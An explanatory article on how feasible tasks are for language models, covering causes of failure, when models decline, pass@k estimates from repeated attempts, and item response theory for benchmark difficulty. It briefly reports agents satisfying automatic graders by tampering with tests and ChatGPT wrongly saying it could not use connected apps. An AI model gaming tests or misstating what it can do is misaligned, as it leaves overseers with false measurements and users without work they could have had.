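# How feasible a task is for a language model, and when the model should decline it

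## What does it mean for a task to be feasible for a language model?

A task's feasibility for a language model is how likely the model is to complete it correctly under stated conditions. A language model, the kind of program that runs chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. An agent is a model connected to other software so that it can act as well as write. Feasibility matters because anyone who wants to know what a model can do needs a scale from easy tasks to impossible ones. It also matters because a model that cannot do a task often produces something that looks like a finished result, and users would be better off if it declined.

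Whether a language model can do a task usually depends on the model's setup, including what tools it has. *Defining Boundaries* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2024) lists "Book a flight for me next month" as a task that language models cannot do. This is still true of the models the paper covers, which take in and produce only text and have no tools, so they can write that they have booked a seat but cannot reserve one.

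Whether a task is feasible for a model depends partly on its tools. In July 2026, American Express Global Business Travel launched an integration that lets Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, book corporate trips, according to PYMNTS's *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel* (2026). On 12 November, Travelport, which connects airlines to booking platforms, announced with three partners that an AI agent had completed a live purchase, from search to ticketing. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the agent fetched current offers from a large airline, the traveller approved a specific booking and price, and the payment went through without exposing the card number to the agent. This was a demonstration, and the companies gave no date for a public service. A day earlier, United Airlines had said in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents*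 (2026) that it would block unauthorised personal agents from its own platforms and from sales through travel agencies. An agent without United's permission may therefore be able to book a flight on another airline but not on United, even though both tasks require the same skill.

Feasibility also depends on the information the user supplies. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) points out that an agent needs the traveller's personal details and a means of payment to book a flight. Mills's *Seeking Value* (2026) gives the example of a request to book a trip within company policy, which leaves open whose policy applies and what it restricts. Someone has to settle both questions before any system can confirm a reservation.

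Feasibility also depends on how much effort the user and the model put in. Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT at first responded that it could not use the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps, although the testers had already connected them. After more prompting, each app worked. A user who stopped at the first reply would have concluded that the task was impossible, so a model's statements about what it can do are weak evidence of what is feasible.

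Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks that an agent carries out on a computer. Engineers varied the machine's resources across six settings and kept the model, the surrounding software and the tasks the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap on resources than under strict limits. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes. But beyond about three times the recommended allocation, success rose faster than crashes fell, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory.

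Whether a task is feasible depends on the system attempting it and the conditions it works under. For example, "Can a language model book a flight?" can't be answered without specifying the model, its tools, the information it has and how much effort it can use.

### Items, attempts and success probability

In measuring feasibility, an *item* is one question or task instance in a test, and an *attempt* is one run of a model at one item. "Book a flight" is a kind of request that covers many items, from a one-way ticket between two large cities to a six-stop journey for a family with an expired voucher. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, uses "task" for an item and "trial" for an attempt.

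The *success probability* of an item is the chance that a given model, with given tools and effort, completes it correctly in one attempt. It is a probability because a model's outputs vary, so the same model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. An average over a whole test hides such differences and depends on which items the test's makers chose.

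In this definition, "correctly" refers to the state of the world after the attempt. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but it has succeeded only if the database holds a reservation. "A given model" always means a model inside software that passes it inputs and carries out its actions. A test of an agent measures the model and the software together, and the software may be the cause of a poor score.

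Feasibility ranges from impossible, where the probability of success is zero, to nearly certain. A task is *infeasible* if the system cannot complete it under the stated conditions, so the same task may be feasible under different conditions.

### Four reasons for failure

An attempt can fail because **no valid result exists**. The request may rest on a false premise, as when a traveller asks for a seat on an airline's Sunday flight but the airline does not fly on Sundays. It may also contradict itself, as when the traveller wants to leave on 5 May and return on 3 May. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) notes that about a quarter of the questions in CREPE, a collection of real questions from an internet forum, rest on a false premise. Agents face the same problem when a user asks for a form field, product or code repository that does not exist, and *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests how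 they handle such requests.

In other cases a valid result exists, but **the system lacks information** it needs to find it. For example, the traveller may not have given a date or said whose travel policy applies. Test designers also leave out necessary information. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found a task could require a script without specifying where to save it. The grading program checked only one location, so an agent could fail even if its script was perfect.

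**A tool or channel may be missing.** Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, give the example of an agent that can search for and compare products but cannot pay because the payment interface is unavailable. They built over a thousand infeasible tasks by running several agents on solvable tasks, noting which tools every successful run had used, and removing those tools. United's restriction has the same effect, although the booking system still exists, because the airline has closed it to certain callers.

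Finally, the task may be **beyond the model's present ability**, even though it is possible and the agent has everything it needs. For example, the agent may have the dates, the card and the connection, but misread the fare rules on a complicated itinerary four times out of five.

These four look alike from the outside because each shows up as a failed attempt. When a strong model fails, the cause is often something other than a lack of ability. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails an item in all of 100 attempts, the most likely explanation is that the item is broken. People can also wrongly judge a task impossible, and that judgment is only as reliable as their search for other ways to do the task. On a flight-booking problem in a customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that the test's designers had not foreseen. The grader marked it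 as a failure, although the customer would have been better off. Cheng and colleagues had people check a sample of 283 of their constructed tasks, and the checkers confirmed a little over 94% as infeasible.

The four reasons also differ in whether they come in degrees, and in what would remove them.

| Reason for failure | In what sense it has degrees | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| No valid result exists | A false premise has none; with conflicting demands, how far one of them must give way | A different request |
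| Information is missing | How much is missing, and how often a guess would be right | An answer from the user, or a search |
| A tool or channel is missing | How many tools are missing, or how far the task exceeds a limit | A new connection, a permission or a larger allowance |
| Beyond present ability | Success probability | A better model, and sometimes more effort |

In the table, "degree" can mean either the current probability of success or the distance past a limit, which is how much would have to change before success became possible. If a machine allows 4 gigabytes of memory, a method that needs 5 will fail every time, and so will one that needs 50, but a small upgrade would be enough only for the first. Similarly, a request for a ticket under $300 can't be met whether the cheapest seat costs $310 or $900, but the traveller will probably raise the limit if it costs $310.

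An agent that lacks information it needs can still succeed by guessing. If it has to guess which of two equally likely airports a traveller means, it will be right about half of the time. An agent that knows the airport but botches half of its bookings has the same measured success rate of 50%. A better model would help only the agent that knows the airport.

The reasons can also combine. Anthropic describes a statistics task in Terminal-Bench on which some models begin by installing many standard software packages. Under a tight memory limit, the machine runs out of memory before these models start writing the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay under the limit. The memory limit and the model's habit of installing packages first are equally reasonable explanations for the failure.

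Improvements in models mainly affect the last row of the table, where progress has been fast. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing reported faults in real software, rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year, according to Anthropic. Tasks in the tool row become feasible when engineers build a connection, and they can become infeasible again, as United's customers found. More capable models will also get better at noticing that a date is missing and asking for it, but they cannot know a preference that nobody has stated. A return flight that leaves before the outward one will stay impossible, and a better model can only point out the contradiction sooner.

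### The logistic curve

For tasks that are possible but hard, researchers often want a formula that links success probability to the strength of the model and the hardness of the item. The usual one comes from the statistics of educational testing. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use it in this form:

probability of success = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

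Here θ is the model's *ability* and b is the item's *difficulty*, both on the same scale, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The probability of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 0.50 when the two are equal, 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty, 0.88 when it is two units above, and 0.27 when it is one unit below. Each unit increase in ability relative to difficulty multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 2.7.

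Because of the curve's shape, a model can improve without showing it on tasks that are much too hard. A one-unit gain in ability raises the success probability by 23 percentage points on an evenly matched item. On an item five units above the model's ability, the same gain raises it from 0.7% to 1.8%, which a test with a few attempts per item would miss.

The curve also approaches 0 without ever reaching it, so it cannot represent a strictly impossible task. If the data include a question with no valid answer and every model fails it, the formula treats the question as extremely difficult rather than impossible. Whoever fits the curve has to find and remove such questions by other means.

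### Declining, and the confidence behind it

A model *declines*, or *abstains*, when it gives no definite answer or stops a task because a correct result is impossible or too unlikely. How unlikely is too unlikely depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. An agent can decline by reporting the problem, writing to the user or ending the run, which are the options agents have in the impossible tasks of *MIRAGE-Bench*.

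To decline at the right time, a model needs some estimate of its chance of success. One way researchers judge such estimates is by *calibration*, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. A model that is right on 60% of all items and states 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which items to decline.

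*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case, such as a feasible task, above a random negative one, such as an infeasible task. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence score would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration.

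A model's confidence in its answer can be better at predicting one kind of failure than another. Wagner tested five open models of modest size on answerable and unanswerable questions, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the words of its own answer. A simple classifier trained on this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84. The figures were lower for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, at 0.54 to 0.67, and fell to between 0.50 and 0.58 on the forum questions with false premises. The models were about as confident when answering a question with a false premise as when answering a sound one. A system that declines whenever this kind of confidence is low will decline some of the questions that are too hard for it, but will still attempt most of those that have no answer.

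Declining a task because it is infeasible is different from refusing a harmful request, which a model should do whether or not it is able to comply. Both may appear as "I can't help with that". *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, distinguishes between whether a question has an answer, how confident the model is, and whether the request fits human values. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to explain it, and the refusal is more important the more capable the model is. A model that declines to book a flight because it has no booking tool would be right to book it once it had one.

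## What do repeated attempts show about whether a model can do a task?

The most direct way to estimate a model's chance of success on an item is to run the model on it many times and count the successes. If an agent books the right flight in 2 of 10 attempts, the estimate is 20%. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. But the method works without a theory of what makes the task hard, and without other models or people for comparison.

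In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems they had written. An attempt succeeded if the program passed the problem's automated tests. On the three problems they print as examples, a single attempt had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of success. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems when given one attempt at each, and 70.2% at least once when given 100.

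### At least one success, or success every time

*Pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k attempts fail. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its items.

Nobody knows p exactly, so Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts. They make n attempts at an item, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and calculate

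pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible choices that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 2 successes and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them miss both successes. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53.

Chen and colleagues show that putting an observed success rate straight into the first formula gives a biased estimate. For the observed 20%, this shortcut gives 0.49. Suppose the true success probability is 0.5 and a tester makes two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. Averaged over the possible outcomes of those attempts, the shortcut gives 0.63 and the estimator gives exactly 0.75.

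The estimator assumes that the attempts are independent runs on the same item. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that take one program, count how many test cases it passes, and treat each test case as an attempt. A program that passes 9 of 10 tests is one failed attempt, and its result doesn't show whether a second program would have passed all 10.

Pass@k suits a user who can try again and keep the best result. A company whose agent books staff travel needs every booking to be right, so the more suitable measure is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k and is often written pass^k. The two measures diverge quickly for the three success probabilities in the Codex examples.

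| Success probability in one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | All 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 0.17 | 84% | over 99.9% | nearly 0 |
| 0.005 | 5% | 39% | nearly 0 |

An item with a success rate of 0.9 looks solved on the first measure, but at that rate there is about a two-in-three chance of at least one mistake in ten bookings.

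Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex further on correct programs, and it solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. It solved 77.5% when they used the tests to choose from 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when they instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. Most of the benefit of repeated attempts therefore depended on having a way to check them.

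### What a run of failures proves

A model that fails an item on every attempt may still have a success probability well above zero. The usual upper limit is the probability at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit is 31% after eight straight failures, 3% after 100, and 0.03% after 10,000. For large n, it is about 3/n.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalysed public data in which Llama 3, an older open model from Meta, made 10,000 attempts at each item in several tests. The 70-billion-parameter version never succeeded on 87 of 140 programming-contest problems. No practical number of retries would have helped much on those problems, although the data can't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of success from zero. In a set of school mathematics problems, one item had 13 successes in 10,000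 attempts, while every other item had a success rate above 20%. A tester who made 100 attempts at that item would have seen no success about 88% of the time, and might have called it impossible.

These limits apply only to the tester's setup. For Singh and Singh, that includes the maximum output length, the program that extracts the answer and the scoring rule. Other parts of the setup can also change the result.

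The results of repeated attempts depend partly on *temperature*, the setting that controls how much a model's outputs vary. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. Attempts at a higher temperature are individually worse but less likely to repeat the same mistake.

The budget of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, can also affect whether an attempt succeeds. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions, the research organisation Epoch AI has used a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens per question. A run that exceeds the limit before the model submits an answer ends at once and counts as a failure, though a longer run might have succeeded. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that the team extended a model's thinking time from minutes to hours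 when preparing it for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and saw "surprising gains".

Software settings can also affect a model's score. OpenAI reports that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and the other condensed long histories.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tries to reduce failures of this kind before it records a score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR staff first run a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the surrounding software that suits it, and fix spurious failures. After the main test, they check whether the model had enough tokens. Even so, nobody can try every prompt and tool, so a measured success rate is best read as a lower bound on what the model could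 do with a better setup.

The lower bound holds only if the recorded successes are real. An agent may satisfy an automatic grader without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests. METR looks for such cases in its runs using keyword searches and language models, and human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them.

### How success grows with more attempts

If a model has a 0.5 probability of solving an item on each attempt, the chance that seven attempts all fail is less than 1%. On a benchmark, the share of unsolved items falls more slowly because the items vary in difficulty. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is again 0.5, but the expected share of unsolved items after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so reaching 1% takes 99 attempts. The early attempts solve the easy items, and the later ones go mostly to items that the model rarely gets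 right.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives how the share of unsolved items falls with the number of attempts, k. If the number of very hard items follows a power law as success probability approaches zero, the unsolved share falls in proportion to 1/k^α. The exponent α is small when a benchmark has many items with tiny success probabilities. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is twice as many when α is 1 and sixteen times as many when α is 0.25. If 10% of items have a success probability of exactly zero, pass@k, the share of items solved at least once in k attempts, will never exceed 90%.

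*When More Sampling Hurts* also shows that repeated attempts help less when they are correlated. If a model tends to misread a question the same way each time, ten attempts may be little better than one. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with the average success rate as p, then gives only an upper limit on the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Running a model many times on a task takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to forecast pass@k at large k from a small number of attempts. The common method fits a straight line to the early results on logarithmic scales, which assumes a power law. According to Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, this often goes wrong because the power law holds only for large k, and the early part of the curve may have a different slope. The points on the curve also all come from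 the same attempts, so they are not independent.

An alternative method uses beta distributions to estimate how success probabilities vary across items, then calculates pass@k from that estimate. It also makes more attempts at the items that look hardest, because items with success probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 will both be solved long before the thousandth attempt. When checked against 10,000 attempts per item, its forecasts were more accurate than those from earlier methods. The method assumes that every item has some chance of success and that each attempt starts afresh, so it does not cover an agent that reads an error message and corrects its program.

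Singh and Singh accept that such forecasts can be useful but show that they depend heavily on the assumed curve. Knowing how many items had each number of successes in n attempts determines pass@k only for k up to n. For example, an item with a success probability of 1 in 1,000 and one with 1 in 100,000 will both almost always show no success in 16 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the model will solve the first 63% of the time and the second 1% of the time. For one Llama 3 model on competition mathematics, the results of 16 attempts per item were compatible with failure rates at 1,000 attempts that differed by a factor of more than 2,600. More attempts per item would have narrowed this range, but more items would not. On the school mathematics set, with success rates smoothed so that none was exactly zero, the beta forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85.

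### Why an average can mislead

An average success rate of 50% can mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. METR found a result between these two for a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent's time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half of the time, falls in this range, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

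How much retrying helps depends on how the success probability varies across tasks, as well as on its average. If every task had a success probability of 0.5, at least one of five attempts would succeed on 97% of tasks. If the model always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and solved the rest with probability 0.5, the average would be the same, but at least one of five attempts would succeed on only 66%. The model would be much more reliable in the second case, with all five attempts succeeding on 34% of tasks, compared with 3% in the first.

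The division into thirds is approximate because METR's procedure uses only six runs per task. Six failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to 39%, and six successes with one as low as 61%. Some of the tasks that the agent failed every time may therefore belong in the mixed group.

### From never solved to sometimes solved

Open research problems are a useful test of what failure proves, because people have already tried and failed to solve them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results from an internal model. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, noted that there was no information on how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. The ten successes prove that those problems were feasible for the model, but nobody can calculate its success rate without the number of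 failures.

In a larger release on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems and reported that its model had attempted about 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. If only full solutions count, the rate is about 6%.

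The count also depends on checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October the company had repaired 14 others, according to Leech and colleagues. They also report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For those results, readers only need to check that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem.

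The 9% is a rate for the whole collection of problems, not the success probability of any one of them. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. For each solved problem, one correct proof shows that the model's success probability was above zero. The evidence that the 3,600 or so unsolved problems are infeasible is weak. If the model failed its only attempt at a problem, the 95% limit rules out only success probabilities above 95%.

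OpenAI also put much less effort into most of the attempts than it could have. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's assistant that thinks longer about each question, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. For the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI used 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). OpenAI says they reached a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, as quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Some of the 3,600 remaining problems may need only a second attempt, and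 others may need as much effort as Navier–Stokes or a stronger model.

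## How is difficulty estimated from the results of many models?

Repeated attempts show how often one model solves an item. To build a difficulty scale that applies to many models, researchers use a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each item. They usually apply *item response theory*, a family of statistical formulas from educational testing, to estimate each item's difficulty and each model's ability together.

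### Why the failure rate is not enough

The share of models that fail an item is an obvious measure of its difficulty, but it is misleading when different models attempt different items. In this invented table, all four models attempted items 1 to 3, but only A and B attempted item 4, and only C and D attempted item 5.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
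| A | pass | fail | fail | pass | not run |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | not run |
| C | fail | pass | pass | not run | pass |
| D | pass | pass | pass | not run | fail |
| Failure rate | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Items 3, 4 and 5 have the same failure rate. But on the shared items, C and D passed five of their six attempts, while A and B passed three of six. Item 5 is probably harder than item 4, because one of the stronger models failed item 5 and only a weaker model failed item 4. Fitting the simplest formula in item response theory to this table gives difficulties of −0.87 for item 4, 0 for item 3 and 0.87 for item 5.

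Real tables have gaps like these. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2025), describes a table of results for 72 models on 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table is only 88.8% full because older models attempted only the earlier problems. Newer models tend to be more capable, so a raw failure rate would make the latest problems look easier than they are. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations in which simple averages give wrong results on incomplete tables and item response theory gives correct ones. Outside language tasks, though, the simulated data came from an item response formula, which favours that method.

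If every model attempts every item, the simplest formula ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates. Two items with the same number of passes get the same difficulty, regardless of which models passed them. Distinguishing those items requires a formula with more than one number per item.

### One, two or three numbers per item

The *one-parameter* formula is the same logistic curve as before, P = σ(θ − b), with ability θ and difficulty b. A model with an ability of 1 has a 0.73 chance of solving an item at b = 0 and a 0.27 chance at b = 2. The formula assumes that the ratio between two models' odds of passing is the same on every item. In the example, the fitted abilities are −0.87 for A and B and 0.87 for C and D, so C's odds of passing any item are about 5.7 times A's.

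Real items differ in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. For example, strong and weak models may fail a badly worded question about equally often. The *two-parameter* formula, P = σ(a(θ − b)), accounts for this by giving each item a *discrimination*, a, which sets how steeply success rises with ability. With a = 2, the model with ability 1 has success probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 on the two items. With a = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38.

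*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. When discrimination varies between items, there is also no single order of difficulty that holds for every model. Suppose one item has a = 2 and b = 1, and another has a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. A model with an ability of −1 solves the first item 2% of the time and the second item 22% of the time. A model with an ability of 2 solves them 88% and 56% of the time, which reverses their order of difficulty.

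Multiple-choice questions cause a different problem, because a model that knows nothing still picks the right one of four options about 25% of the time. If models with an ability of 0 can only guess at a question, the one-parameter formula gives it a difficulty of about 1.1, however hard it really is. The *three-parameter* formula adds a guessing rate, c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains this as "knowledge or random guessing", where the test-taker either knows the answer or guesses, and a guess is right with probability c. With c = 0.25 and a = 1, the chances of a correct answer on the two items at b = 0 and b = 2 become 0.80 and 0.45.

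Whether the two-parameter formula's extra numbers are worth estimating depends on how many models supply the data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits this formula to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Sun and colleagues chose the one-parameter formula for their 25 benchmarks, adding a guessing rate for multiple-choice questions. One parameter scored better than two on 21 of the 25 under a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and the two-parameter fits had numerical problems on the other four.

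These findings are compatible. The safety study had 192 models, while Sun and colleagues had 12 for most of their benchmarks. The items in Sun and colleagues' benchmarks may well differ in discrimination, but 12 models are too few to estimate it separately for each item.

Difficulty also seems to be the most stable of the three numbers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares estimates from translated versions of the same benchmarks. Difficulty agreed best across languages, followed by guessing and then discrimination. The disagreements came from particular items rather than whole languages.

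### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

The abilities and difficulties are both unknown, so both must be estimated. For any set of guesses, the formula gives a probability for each pass and fail in the table. The product of these probabilities is the *likelihood*, and *joint maximum-likelihood estimation* looks for the abilities and difficulties that make it as large as possible. A computer can do this by repeatedly improving the abilities while the difficulties stay fixed, then improving the difficulties while the abilities stay fixed.

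Fitting the formula means estimating many unknowns. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a teaching text, counts 1,010 for a two-parameter fit to 1,000 people and only 5 items. Benchmarks usually have more items than models. With 12 models and 500 items, even the one-parameter formula has 512 unknowns, 500 of which are difficulties.

At the best fit, the expected number of passes on each item equals the observed number. In the example, the fitted chances of passing item 3 are 0.29 each for A and B and 0.71 each for C and D. They add up to 2, the number of models that passed.

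The zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b, and so every prediction, unchanged. An item at 2 is therefore not "twice as hard" as an item at 1. Researchers fix the zero by convention, such as by setting the average ability to 0, as in the example. Difficulties from separate fits are comparable only if something links the scales, such as shared items or models. In the two-parameter formula, the unit of the scale is arbitrary too.

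Joint estimation can go wrong when each model attempts only a few items, but Truong and Koyejo find that it works well in practice when each model attempts more than 100. Another method treats abilities as draws from a bell curve and averages over them instead of estimating each one. Bayesian fitting also puts a *prior* on the difficulties. A prior is a distribution describing which values are plausible before anyone sees the results. Sun and colleagues use a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for both abilities and difficulties. A prior like this sets the zero point of the scale and pulls extreme estimates towards the middle, most strongly for items with few results. Sun and colleagues got very similar estimates overall with several other priors, but the prior matters a great deal for an item that no model solves.

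### An item that no model solves

Suppose A, B, C and D all fail a sixth item. With their abilities held at the values above, the chance of four failures is 51% if the item's difficulty is 2, 90% if it is 4, and 99.97% if it is 10. A higher difficulty always fits better, so the item has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty. Matching the data exactly would require a pass probability of zero, which the logistic curve never reaches. *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* shows that, similarly, a test-taker who gets everything right has no finite ability estimate.

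A prior makes the estimate finite. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty for the sixth item is 1.12. Raising the standard deviation to 2 gives 2.14. Truong and Koyejo describe standard deviations from 1 to 2 as standard for difficulties, so a researcher's routine choice can nearly double the estimate. The four failures are good evidence that the item is harder than the others, but its exact place at the top of the scale comes from the prior.

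Items that no model has solved all get the same difficulty estimate if the same models attempted them equally often. They might include a problem that the next model will solve, one that will take another decade, and one with a wrong answer key. Reporting a lower bound on the difficulty of these items would be more honest than reporting a single number.

### Using answer probabilities as well as passes and fails

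A pass-or-fail record leaves out answer probabilities, which are available for many models. A model may give the right option a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.4 on another, and choose it both times. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, propose a "fractional-response" method that fits pass-or-fail results and answer probabilities together. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) had already applied item response theory to answer probabilities and pass rates. The newer method can also include models for which only the final answers are available, including models that reason at length before answering.

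The same two-parameter curve is fitted to both kinds of record. The fit maximises the sum of q log μ + (1 − q) log(1 − μ) over all results, where μ is the success chance the curve predicts and q is 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, or the answer probability itself.

Takayama and Shimizu first tested the method on simulated data. When they started with 100 models with pass-or-fail records, adding 50 models with answer probabilities made the item estimates slightly more precise than adding another 100 pass-or-fail models. A probability is less noisy than a single pass or fail, although the size of the gain depends on how much noise the simulation assumes. Adding pass-or-fail models to 100 models with probabilities made the item estimates worse at first, because the method gives noisy and precise records equal weight.

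They then used real results from MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Answer probabilities came from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and pass-or-fail records came from HELM, a Stanford project. Together the two sources cover 6,544 model entries, but only 22 appear in both. For those 22, the typical standard error of an ability estimate was 0.50 with pass-or-fail records alone, 0.13 with probabilities alone, and 0.18 with both. Adding pass-or-fail records to the probabilities made these estimates less precise, but it put 57 more models on the same scale, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0.

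The two sources also disagreed systematically, with HELM tending to give higher ability estimates. The method assumes that a model's pass/fail record and its probability record have the same average. But a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question, and always picks the most probable option, will pass every time, while its probability record averages only 0.6. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities to passes and fails by taking each model's most probable option, the accuracies came much closer together.

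The estimated discrimination was zero for 3,697 of the questions, about 26%. Success on these questions did not rise with ability, so their difficulty is undefined. The share was especially high in some subjects, such as high school mathematics, where it was 121 of 270 questions. Most of the models in this data are old and small by current standards, and among stronger models, success on the same questions might well rise with ability.

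### Does difficulty depend on which models took the test?

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which rates the demands of each item directly, objects that estimates from item response theory depend on the population of test-takers. *Models*, a chapter in the newer web edition of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, contains a reply. If the one-parameter formula is correct, any sample of models should give the same differences in difficulty between items, apart from noise. The objection therefore matters to the extent that the formula is wrong. For instance, programming questions will look easier relative to history questions among models trained mainly on code than among other models.

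To cover a wide range of ability, Sun and colleagues divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, picked one model at random from each, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. They then left out each of the 12 models in turn and fitted the difficulties again. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. This shows that the results don't depend heavily on any single model. But any two of these fits share at least ten models, so the check doesn't show how much the difficulties would change with a different set of 12.

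In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 models grade students' short answers and treated each answer as an item. They split the models into two halves, estimated the items' difficulties separately from each half, and found a correlation of only about 0.79 between the two sets. When they split the items instead, the two sets of estimates of the models' abilities had a correlation of over 0.99. This difference is expected, because each ability is estimated from many items and each difficulty from only a few models.

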